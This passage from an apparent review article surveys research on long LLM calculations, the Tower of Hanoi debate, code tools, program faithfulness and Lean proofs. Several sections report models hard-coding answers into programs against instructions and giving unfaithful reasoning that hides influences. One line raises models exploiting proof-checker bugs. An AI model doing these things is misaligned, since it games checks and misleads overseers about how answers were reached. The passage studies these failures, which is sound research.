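The assumption of independent errors turns out to be a poor fit. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, including addition, reversing lists and the Tower of Hanoi. They suggest that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens, build up over the text until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. For a task of length c, this gives an accuracy of

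a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this with independent errors, with r chosen so that the two agree at 1,000 steps.

| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
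|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 100% |
| 500 | 61% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 11% |
| 4,000 | 1.8% | 2.8% |

When errors accumulate, a model looks nearly perfect on short tasks and then gets worse quickly, so its success on short calculations is weak evidence of how it will do on long ones. The formula fitted most of the results well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but it fitted once the prompt made the model follow a particular procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model otherwise switches methods as the numbers get longer.

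For the Tower of Hanoi, the models were given a rule that makes planning unnecessary. When the move number is written in binary, the position of the rightmost 1 shows which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure by a small model, Qwen3-4B. With seven disks, it made 22 correct moves and then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. By the rule, move 23 (10111) belongs to the smallest disk. The model went on for 40 more moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although seven disks take at least 127 moves.

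Notation matters even when the model does the whole calculation itself. Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, so that 7869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, which labels each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Pro model did with an ordinary prompt. A simple search tool can also help a model find the right piece of text. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), Mamba and other recurrent alternatives to the transformer worked through graphs of variables written as Python code. With a command that finds every occurrence of a pattern in the text, they succeeded on graphs of 1,000 nodes, larger than those in their training.

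The large models in these tests date from 2025, so the lengths at which they failed shouldn't be taken as limits for current models.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started a public argument about the Tower of Hanoi. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles at increasing sizes and had them write out every move without tools. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight and fell to zero with more. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

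*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One of its objections was clearly right. In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, the models had been marked wrong for not solving cases that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases, but pointed out that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

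Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short, and cited one that had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This can't explain most of the failures. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40, and that is an error rather than a decision to stop. Random sampling doesn't explain the failures either, since DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse at temperature zero. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, although it solved River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

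In the reply, Lawsen asked models to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing the moves. Several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Writing out the 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact score and acknowledges running too few trials for a firm result. According to *The STAR-XAI Protocol* (2025), Khan and colleagues made the related argument that the models had failed at execution in a restrictive setting, and that this is different from being unable to reason.

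Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for these puzzles are standard and probably appear in the training data, so letting a model use one would reveal little about its reasoning. That is a fair objection to the Lua test, because a model could write the function from memory, but their broader conclusion still doesn't follow. Their experiment required the model to work out and list every move itself, while Lawsen's required only a program that would print the moves. A model can know the right method and still make mistakes when carrying it out step by step, as Tong and colleagues found on other algorithmic tasks. The failures when the prompt included the algorithm also suggest mistakes in execution, since those models didn't have to find a method.

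### A million moves without an error

Long calculations in text are possible despite compounding error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system samples answers until one is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next call. It discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these are more often wrong.

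If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is 99.9 percent. With p = 0.99, that chance would be only 34 percent, but raising the required lead to four votes would bring it to 99 percent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. In the actual run, every move was right.

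As with self-consistency, voting can't correct a mistake that most of the samples share, and one such mistake would ruin the solution. Meyerson and colleagues checked for such mistakes by running the model twice on 10,000 random positions, and found none that it got wrong both times. Even so, one position in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. Dividing the task was apparently not enough on its own, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed when asked for a few moves at a time without voting.

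This run shows that a long calculation by language models doesn't have to go wrong. However, ordinary code counted the votes and tracked the position, and the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. The run also took more than three million model calls to do what the six-line program does in seconds.

### A theorem about answers that a model could only guess

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer two proofs that a model with a tool such as a Python interpreter can do strictly more than one that only writes text. The first concerns which responses a model has a realistic chance of producing, meaning a probability of at least some small number ε. The proof goes as follows:

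1. A model with a tool can choose not to use it, so it can write anything that the model without the tool can write.
2. Suppose that a correct response has to contain the output of a *random oracle*, a black box that returns m random bits for each new input and the same bits whenever that input is repeated.
3. The model with the tool asks the oracle. If it produces the correct response with probability p, the model without the tool does so with probability p × 2^−m, because it has to guess every bit.
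4. For large m, one can choose an ε between these two probabilities. The response is then realistic with the tool and unrealistic without it.

With 20 bits and p = 0.5, the chance without the tool is about one in two million.

The argument works because the oracle has information that the model lacks. It would work as well for a thermometer or a phone book, and Lin and Xu extend it to web search. A Python interpreter running an ordinary calculation is different, because the program and its input already determine the result. Lin and Xu describe the random oracle as an idealised version of functions such as SHA-256, which scrambles data into 256 bits. But the steps of SHA-256 are public, and a model could in principle work through them in text instead of guessing. The theorem is therefore about access to outside information, and it does not show that code has any special advantage.

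Step 1 also has a gap. It shows that the model with the tool can write any text-only response, but not that it does so with probability at least ε. If the model uses its tool nine times out of ten, the probability of a given text-only response might fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, which is below an ε of 0.5 percent. Having a tool could therefore make some responses unrealistic.

### A theorem about what fits in the budget

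The second theorem is closer to the Tower of Hanoi. Lin and Xu group responses by the algorithm they use, and call an algorithm feasible if the model can write at least one response that carries it out within a budget of B tokens. The prompt, the model's text and everything that goes into or comes out of the tool all count towards the budget. The proof again has a few short steps:

1. Any algorithm that is feasible without the tool is feasible with it, because the model can leave the tool alone.
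2. Carrying out an algorithm in prose means writing down each step, so the cost grows with the size of the problem.
3. A program for the same algorithm has the same length whatever the size.
4. For any budget, there is a problem large enough that the prose no longer fits and the program still does.

At ten tokens per move, a written-out solution to the Tower of Hanoi exceeds a budget of 64,000 tokens once there are 13 disks, while a program that solves the puzzle only needs a different number in its last line.

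Step 2 is true almost by definition, because a response that skips steps counts as a different algorithm, and this makes the theorem weaker than it looks. It shows that a text-only model can't use some methods on large problems, but the model may still reach the answer by another. In the earlier problem of counting multiples of 3 or 5 but not both, for example, it can't test ten million numbers one by one, but it can get the answer from three divisions. It has serious difficulty only when there is no shortcut or the answer itself is long.

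Step 3 assumes that the program's data add nothing to the budget. Lin and Xu give the example of a single line of Python that solves 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns. But the equations have a million coefficients, which by Lin and Xu's definition count towards the budget if they appear in the prompt or the program. The budget needed stays constant only if the data are already in a file or follow from a simple rule. Similarly, if Python's 32,767 moves for 15 disks go back into the model's context, they take up as many tokens as if the model had written them. A program saves tokens on output when it returns something short or sends its output straight to the user.

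The budget also doesn't count running time. The same six-line program would handle 64 disks, but at a billion moves per second it would take about 585 years. The theorem also assumes one response with one budget. Meyerson and colleagues avoided the theorem's limit by giving each move its own short context, although the total number of tokens still grew with the number of moves.

Neither theorem says how *likely* a model is to write a correct program, so the practical benefit has to come from experiments.

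### Does the tool widen what a model can solve?

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python through reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems. They measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. When k is large, pass@k shows which problems a model can solve at all, rather than which it solves reliably.

| Problems | Attempts | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
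| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 1 | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| | 256 | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| | 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH (512 hard problems) | 1 | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| | 256 | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On the two AIME sets, the gaps at 256 attempts are only two and three problems. The Omni-MATH result is much stronger. Python added 15.4 percent of the problems and lost 1.8 percent, for a net gain of 70 problems.

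The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Python, because the pass@k results label the text-only model as plain Qwen3-8B, while the model with Python had also had extra training. Lin and Xu did train a text-only version, but it doesn't seem to be the one compared here. Earlier work they cite found that such training mostly improves the first attempt and adds little at high k, so the extra training probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Responses were also limited to 16,384 tokens, which may have cut off some long calculations in prose.

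Python also helped on problems that don't obviously call for a program. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suited a standard algorithm, and Python still added about nine points at 256 attempts on the lowest-rated ones. One example asks how many pairs of whole numbers up to 100 allow a certain polygon to exist. The model reduced the geometry to an equation in prose, then wrote a loop that checked all 10,000 pairs for a solution. Nobody would write out that many checks by hand, so the interpreter made this approach worth trying.

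### How many tokens does code save?

*SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025) has a model write its whole solution to a competition mathematics problem as a Python script, with explanations in the comments and the SymPy library for exact algebra. Averaged over three models and three sets of problems, the scripts took 699 output tokens, 77 percent fewer than the 2,991 for chains of thought. Letting the model repair scripts that failed raised the average to 890 tokens. The effect on accuracy varied. With GPT-5-nano, accuracy rose from 51.6 to 61.7 percent on AIME problems but fell from 93.4 to 90.8 percent on the easier MATH-500.

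The 77 percent saving is probably an overestimate, because it leaves out GPT-5-nano's hidden reasoning, which Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues couldn't see. If that model had used 6,000 hidden tokens per problem with each method, both averages would rise by 2,000 tokens and the saving would shrink to 46 percent. The true saving could be higher or lower than that.

When a model reasons at length before and between its programs, the code can be a small part of its output. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b averaged 21,600 tokens per response on hard competition problems and 137 tokens per block of code. It would take nearly 80 such blocks to fill half a response. MiniMax-M2.7 averaged 27,400 tokens per response and 325 per block, and it used no code on about a third of the problems. Both models scored 99.2 percent on AIME 2025.

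## What does running a program check, and what does it leave unchecked?

Besides saving tokens, running a program produces a result that the model did not write and that can reveal its mistakes. The grounding argument is based on this. A sentence in a chain of thought usually lacks such *grounding* because nothing outside the model acts on it. Running a line of Python provides only partial grounding because it can catch only some errors.

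### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They call the text *form* and define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, usually what a speaker wants to convey. In one of their thought experiments, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to imitate one of them. It manages small talk, but when a bear chases the other speaker and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" to any object.

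Bender and Koller make the same argument about code. They define a program's meaning as the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a compiler, or any program's inputs and outputs. They say it would be unfair to ask this model to predict a program's output, because its training data contain nothing about how to run one. But they acknowledge that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input, and that a learner equipped to interpret them would have partial grounding.

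The argument applies only to systems trained on form alone, and developers now also train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, thought it too early to rule out that future models would understand language, but they didn't think it obvious that training on data alone could achieve this. Either way, Bender and Koller's example shows that an interpreter supplies a program's output, which is the part of its meaning that the text leaves out.

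### What tests can teach

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studies the exception for unit tests mathematically. Its learner can't run programs, but it can query whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, as in the Python statement `assert 2 + 6 == 8`. The learner succeeds if it can represent every expression in a way that shows which expressions are equal in any context.

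In plain arithmetic, `2 + 6` is 8 wherever it appears, and the learner always succeeds. It goes through every possible string in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals `2 + 6`. The first match is `8`, and its position in the list becomes the representation. Any other expression equal to 8 gets the same position, so a finite number of queries is enough.

This method can fail when the value of an expression depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages with a secret constant M, which is either a whole number or infinite. Each program contains some number n and tests whether it is less than M:

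```python
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

If M is infinite, `leq()` always equals `True`. Suppose the learner checks whether `leq()` equals `True` for many values of n, the largest of them 1,000, and finds that it does every time. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. The learner would get the same answers in both cases, so it would form the same representations. But for n = 5,000, `leq()` returns `True` if M is infinite and `False` if M is 1,001. However many values the learner checks, some finite M would give the same answers as an infinite one.

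This limit applies to a learner that must be right for every n without a single error. If n has an upper bound, the learner can find M with a few questions by binary search. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect these languages to be harder to learn than code. The proof also assumes that the learner must finish its questions before it finds out which n it will face. A model with an interpreter can get the answer by running the program once on the n it is given. The theorem is therefore a reason to run code when the answer is needed, rather than rely on what a model has learned from examples.

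However, an interpreter determines only what the program means, not what the question means. In the earlier counting problem, 467 is the correct output of the program with `or`, but Python has no access to what the person asking the question wanted to know.

### What an interpreter catches

The counting problem can show which mistakes cause a visible failure and which don't. Each row makes one change to the correct program, which prints 401.

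| Mistake | What Python does |
|---|---|
| Leaving out the colon after the `for` line | Refuses to start (syntax error) |
| Writing `range("1", 1001)`, with text in place of a number | Stops with a type error |
| Misspelling `count` as `coutn` in the line that adds 1 | Stops with a name error |
| Using a `while` loop and forgetting to increase n | Runs until a time limit stops it |
| Writing `range(1, 1000)` | Prints 400 |
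| Copying the 5 from the question as a 6 | Prints 167 |
| Using `or` and so dropping "but not both" | Prints 467 |

The first four mistakes break a rule of the language or keep the program from finishing, while the last three produce valid programs that solve a different problem from the one given.

Failures of the second kind are more common, at least in Tong and colleagues' algorithmic tasks. Running the code raised accuracy on those tasks from 17 to 49 percent, but about half the programs still failed. The table shows each type of failure as a share of each model's failed runs. It excludes programs that ran but produced output the scoring software couldn't parse.

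| Model | Wrong answer | Syntax error | Crash while running | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.3% | 10.1% | 1.9% | 31.8% |
| Codestral | 81.8% | 5.9% | 9.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 77.2% | 14.7% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 77.6% | 17.1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.9% | 4.6% | 19.0% | 3.5% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 60.7% | 5.0% | 32.1% | 2.2% |
| All six | 70.4% | 9.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

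So about 30 percent of failures produced a visible sign of trouble, and a model that received it could have used it as a signal to try again. The share ranges from 18 percent for Codestral to 44 percent for Haiku, mostly because many of Haiku's programs timed out.

The 70 percent figure for wrong answers may be somewhat too high, because the ten suspect tasks that no model solved account for nearly a fifth of all failures. If the table counts all of those failures as wrong answers, the share among the remaining failures is about 64 percent. A wrong answer can also occur without a misreading, as when a program states a routing problem correctly but uses a method that misses the best route.

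### Errors in the translation step

Chen and colleagues' failures on financial questions came mostly from wrong values and wrong logic, and these errors also arose before Python ran anything. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes two ways that translating a problem into symbolic form can fail. A small error in the symbolic version can severely change the result, and lost information can make the problem unsolvable. Similarly, a proof checker can accept a valid formal proof of the wrong statement.

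*FLARE* (2024) explains that translating a question into code is hard because the translator has to supply common knowledge that the question takes for granted and fit loose concepts to strict definitions. Its example is the question "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?" A program could store a taste rating for each part of the plant and check that they are all high, but the model would have to make up the ratings, so the check would add almost nothing.

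### Faithful by construction

Even if running a program can't show that the answer is right, it might show where the answer came from. A trace is *faithful* if it shows how the answer was in fact reached, which is different from being plausible. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give an example of a chain of thought that isn't faithful. John has 13 Lego sets and sells some at $15 each. He buys eight video games at $20 each and has $5 left. The question is how many sets he still has. The model's reasoning assumes that he sold all 13, multiplies and adds various amounts, arrives at $200, and then gives the answer as 0. No step in the reasoning produces the 0. (He needed $165, so he sold 11 sets and has two left.)

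In Lyu and colleagues' method, a model translates the question into a mixture of English comments and code. The comments break the question into smaller ones, note which depend on which, and quote the supporting words from the question. A deterministic solver then runs the code, which may be in Python, the logic language Datalog, or the planning language PDDL, depending on the task. Lyu and colleagues say that this guarantees a faithful explanation, because the answer is the result of running the code. With Codex, the method beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks, with relative gains from 3.4 percent in planning to 21.4 percent in working out family relationships.

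The guarantee covers only the path from the code to the answer. Lyu and colleagues say they don't claim the translation into code is interpretable. In one example, the question is whether an apple would sink in water. The model writes that an apple has a density of about 0.75 grams per cubic centimetre and water a density of 1, and Datalog compares the two. The program accurately shows how the comparison led to "no", but it can't show why the model wrote 0.75. In the main experiments, nothing constrained how the comments relate to the code either, so a comment could describe one calculation while the code carried out another.

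In *Logic-LM* (2023), which also has a model translate problems for a solver, the guarantee holds only if the problem is formulated correctly. This seems to be a different use of the word "faithful". For Lyu and colleagues, the program that prints 467 is a faithful explanation of a wrong answer, which is useful because anyone who reads the code can find the mistaken `or`.

### Programs with the answer written in

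A model can also defeat the purpose of the guarantee by working out the answer itself and writing it into the program:

```python
count = 401
print(count)
```

Python runs this, and the program does determine the output, but it doesn't show where 401 came from. In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for a program of thought on algorithmic tasks, and over half the programs had the answer hard-coded. Another 6.3 percent had syntax errors, and 11.5 percent returned the wrong type of value.

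In one example, the question is how many large objects in a picture are in front of a cyan object and behind a brown ball. The program sets two counters to zero, follows them with comments that work through the picture, then resets the counters to 2 and 1 and adds them to get 3. The correct answer is 1. Python does only the addition, and the rest is a chain of thought written as comments.

### Extract, write, check, revise

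Stein and colleagues propose a method called per-instance program synthesis (PIPS) to avoid such programs. It needs no test cases or example answers. When it uses code, it works as follows:

1. The model extracts the relevant data from the question into a structured list. For the picture, this gives the colour, material, shape, size and position of each object.
2. The model writes a function that takes this list as its input and returns the answer.
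3. Python runs the function, and a model reviews the code, the data and the result. It checks whether the code uses its input to compute the answer, returns a value in the right format and contains no obvious bugs. It also looks for errors in the extracted data, for simpler solutions and for implausible results.
4. If the review finds a problem, the model revises the data, the program or both, with the earlier attempts and comments in view. The loop ends when a program passes or after 30 rounds.

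They tested PIPS on 30 sets of questions and classed 17 as mostly algorithmic. They report harmonic means, which depend most on the hardest tasks. By that measure, Gemini scored 10.7 percent in prose, 11.5 percent with a program of thought and 20.1 percent with PIPS. The ordinary averages below, calculated from their results for each task, weight all tasks equally.

| Model | Tasks | Prose | Program of thought | PIPS |
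|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17 algorithmic | 27.7% | 26.5% | 33.4% |
| | 13 other | 35.0% | 32.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17 algorithmic | 35.8% | 42.6% | 43.3% |
| | 13 other | 36.5% | 33.8% | 35.8% |
| o4-mini | 17 algorithmic | 53.1% | 55.3% | 61.9% |
| | 13 other | 42.8% | 38.8% | 42.0% |

On algorithmic tasks, PIPS beat ordinary program of thought by about seven points for two of the models and by less than one point for the third. On the other tasks, where it mostly used prose, it did about as well as prose alone. With Gemini, it cost three to four times as much as either alternative.

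On the hardest algorithmic tasks, Stein and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 20.0 points on questions where PIPS had fixed a syntax error, but by only 5.2 points where it had replaced a hard-coded answer with a real calculation. In a bracket-matching task, the share of Gemini's solutions with non-trivial code rose from 2 to 90 percent while accuracy fell from 8.1 to 5.0 percent. But a similar change in GPT-4.1-mini's programs on the same task raised accuracy from 17.5 to 50.6 percent.

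A program can also pass the review and give the right answer without following the question. One question asks for the colour of a small shiny object behind a big ball that is to the right of a big metal object. The accepted program stores a single coordinate for each object and uses it for both "behind" and "to the right of". The metal object has coordinate 5.0, and the program picks a ball at 1.5, which is on the wrong side. It still returns the correct answer, "brown". Stein and colleagues acknowledge that data extraction is still not guaranteed to be faithful.

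### Choosing between prose and code

For tasks that aren't algorithmic, hard-coding the answer may be the only option. Nobody can compute whether a caption is funny, so any program that answers must already contain the judgement. Forcing the models to write more elaborate programs for such tasks lowered their scores. Gemini's harmonic mean on them was 19.9 percent in prose, 16.6 percent with programs of thought and 15.1 percent when PIPS always had to use code.

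PIPS therefore chooses between code and prose before attempting each question. The model first estimates ten probabilities, such as the chance that its first program would run correctly, or that code would handle special cases better than prose. A simple statistical classifier, trained on a fifth of the questions, then uses these estimates to choose. For example, with all three models, PIPS chose code to sort words by an altered alphabet and prose to find the first mistake in someone else's account of sorting a list.

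The choice matters only when one method would succeed and the other fail, which happened on 24.8 percent of questions. For Gemini, the switch picked the right method in 65.3 percent of those cases, while random choice would be right in 50 percent. The switch raised the harmonic mean by about two points. A perfect switch would have answered roughly another 9 percent of all questions correctly. Using only the tenth estimate, the model's direct judgment of which method is more reliable, worked almost as well for Gemini and o4-mini without any training, but clearly worse for GPT-4.1-mini.

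### When the model solves the problem before writing the program

Newer models usually reason at length in prose before they write any code. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 such responses from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B to problems about scheduling meetings, solving logic puzzles and stacking blocks. The prompt told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85 percent of the responses the models tried out possible solutions in their prose anyway, and often reached a complete answer.

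The programs usually computed the answer again without using this work. Of the 1,791 that ran, 47 had a hard-coded answer, and 40 of those came from one model on one set of problems. Another 88 contained some of the decisions from the prose, and 28 searched in an order that led to the answer in the prose. The hard-coding rate, under 3 percent, is far lower than Stein and colleagues found. The models are newer and their prompt included a warning, but the two teams also used different tasks and definitions, so the lower rate doesn't show that the problem is disappearing.

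How a program was written mattered most when the answer in the prose was wrong. In those cases, none of the 19 hard-coded programs gave a correct result, compared with 32 percent of the 84 that computed the answer independently. But 37 of those 84 printed the same wrong answer as the prose. Amonkar and colleagues note that their model-based labels may have missed some subtle copying. A misread condition would also produce matching wrong answers, because the same mistake would appear in both the prose and the program. When the prose was right, all 26 hard-coded programs passed, so checking outputs can't distinguish them from programs that do the search.

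Prose on its own offers no firmer guarantee. In the research that Amonkar and colleagues review, models didn't mention hints that had influenced their answers (2023 and 2025), justified answers after the fact (2025), and kept the same answer when researchers cut short or corrupted their reasoning (2023). The models in those experiments solved the problems themselves. With a program, readers can at least inspect the last step. But when the program just prints a copied answer, the reasoning is more likely to be in the prose before it, which outsiders can't always see. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini return at most a summary of their reasoning, which is why Amonkar and colleagues excluded them.

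### Closing the gap

Amonkar and colleagues found a reliable way to prevent hard-coding. They replaced the names, times and other values in the scheduling problems with placeholders such as `Person1` and `T1`, and gave the real values to the program only when it ran. A model can't hard-code an answer that depends on values it hasn't seen. This reduced the amount of solving in the prose by 97 percent without lowering accuracy, while warnings in the prompt reduced it by at most about a quarter. The method works only if a problem's values can be separated from its structure, and it doesn't prevent the model from misreading the problem. A program for "how many integers from 1 to N are divisible by A or B, but not both" can still use `or` where it needs an exclusive or.

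Tests written independently of the program can catch some of these misreadings. Someone who has read only the question can work out by hand that the answer is 6 for the integers up to 15. The program with `or` returns 7, so it fails. The program that stops one integer too early passes, because 15 doesn't count anyway, but it fails a second test for the integers up to 10, where it returns 4 instead of 5. The program with `or` passes this second test, so both tests are needed. Independence matters as much as the number of tests, because a model that misses "but not both" will probably write 7 as the expected answer for the first test, and its program will pass.

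For a scheduling problem, separate software can also check the proposed meeting against everyone's calendar. If that software encodes the conditions correctly, the check exposes a wrong answer whether the program computed it or copied it. Finding wrong data requires comparing the data with their source. The supporting quotations in Lyu and colleagues' programs would help, because software can confirm that each quotation appears in the question and contains the number used in the code. Facts that the question doesn't state, such as the density of an apple, have to come from a reference work or a measurement.

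## How do prose and formal proof compare in mathematics?

Unlike a test, which checks a program on one input, a mathematical proof has to cover every case. A formal proof is written in a language strict enough for software to check each step. The executor is a proof checker, which starts from a stated theorem and rejects any trace that doesn't prove it. The main remaining risk is that the stated theorem is not the intended one.

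Mathematicians mostly use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives Mathlib as the main reason for choosing Lean. Mathlib is a large library of formalized mathematics, so new proofs can build on its definitions and theorems.

### One theorem in prose and in Lean

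Here is a proof in prose that the sum of two even numbers is even:

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2k and b = 2m for some whole numbers k and m. So a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is even.

In Lean, it could look like this:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
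```

The first three lines state the theorem. `ha` and `hb` are the assumptions that a and b are each twice some number (`∃` means "there exists"), and the third line is the claim that a + b is too. The other three lines are the proof. The `obtain` lines name the two numbers k and m, and the last line gives k + m as the number whose double is a + b. `omega` is an automatic procedure that proves the remaining equation. If `k + m` were replaced with `k * m`, `omega` would fail and Lean would report an error.

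Procedures like `omega` can be complicated, but nobody has to trust them, because they produce a detailed proof that the *kernel*, a small program, checks step by step against fixed logical rules. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that if the proof passes, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter how anyone found the proof. A language model can therefore make thousands of bad guesses without making an accepted proof less reliable.

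The kernel can also have bugs. The September release notes for Lean (2026) describe three kernel flaws that could let it accept false proofs, which AI testing found and the developers fixed. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends running a proof through several independently written checkers, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability. Some people worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, but Breitner has not yet seen one do so unless asked to.

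### The Olympiad, 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets high-school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried the problems with two formal systems. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 used its own language for geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

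A year later, OpenAI scored 35 points with a general-purpose reasoning model that wrote its proofs in prose. According to the announcement reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, the model read the official problem statements, kept to the students' time limits and had no tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Google DeepMind also scored 35 with a version of Gemini that wrote its proofs in prose within the time limit, and the contest's own coordinators graded them.

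The formal systems of 2025 solved about as many problems as the prose systems. ByteDance's Seed-Prover completed four proofs and part of a fifth in three days, earning 30 points, and finished the fifth later. Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, combined prose reasoning with Lean and proved five. The prose systems were faster and didn't need anyone to translate the problems into a formal language, but people had to read their solutions to check them. The systems used different models and amounts of computation, so the scores can't show which medium suits a given model better.

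Grading is harder for research problems. In February 2026, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* presented prose attempts at ten of them, and in some cases people had chosen the best of several attempts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, at least five were probably correct. Experts rejected one that OpenAI had been confident about and were still reviewing several others.

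### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an internal model on 372 problems, and it withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

Kevin Buzzard, a formalization expert at Imperial College London, notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. This is weak evidence that Lean keeps errors out, because all three withdrawals stem from one error, and a single error placed at random would more likely than not have landed among the roughly 55 percent of manuscripts without Lean code.

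A paper can also have Lean code without a formal proof of its main result. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code. For around 38 of them (13 percent), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

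### Prose first, Lean afterwards

In most recent cases with a clear record, Lean was used after the discovery. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) reports that an internal model found the arguments, using about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which formalized each argument in Lean after that.

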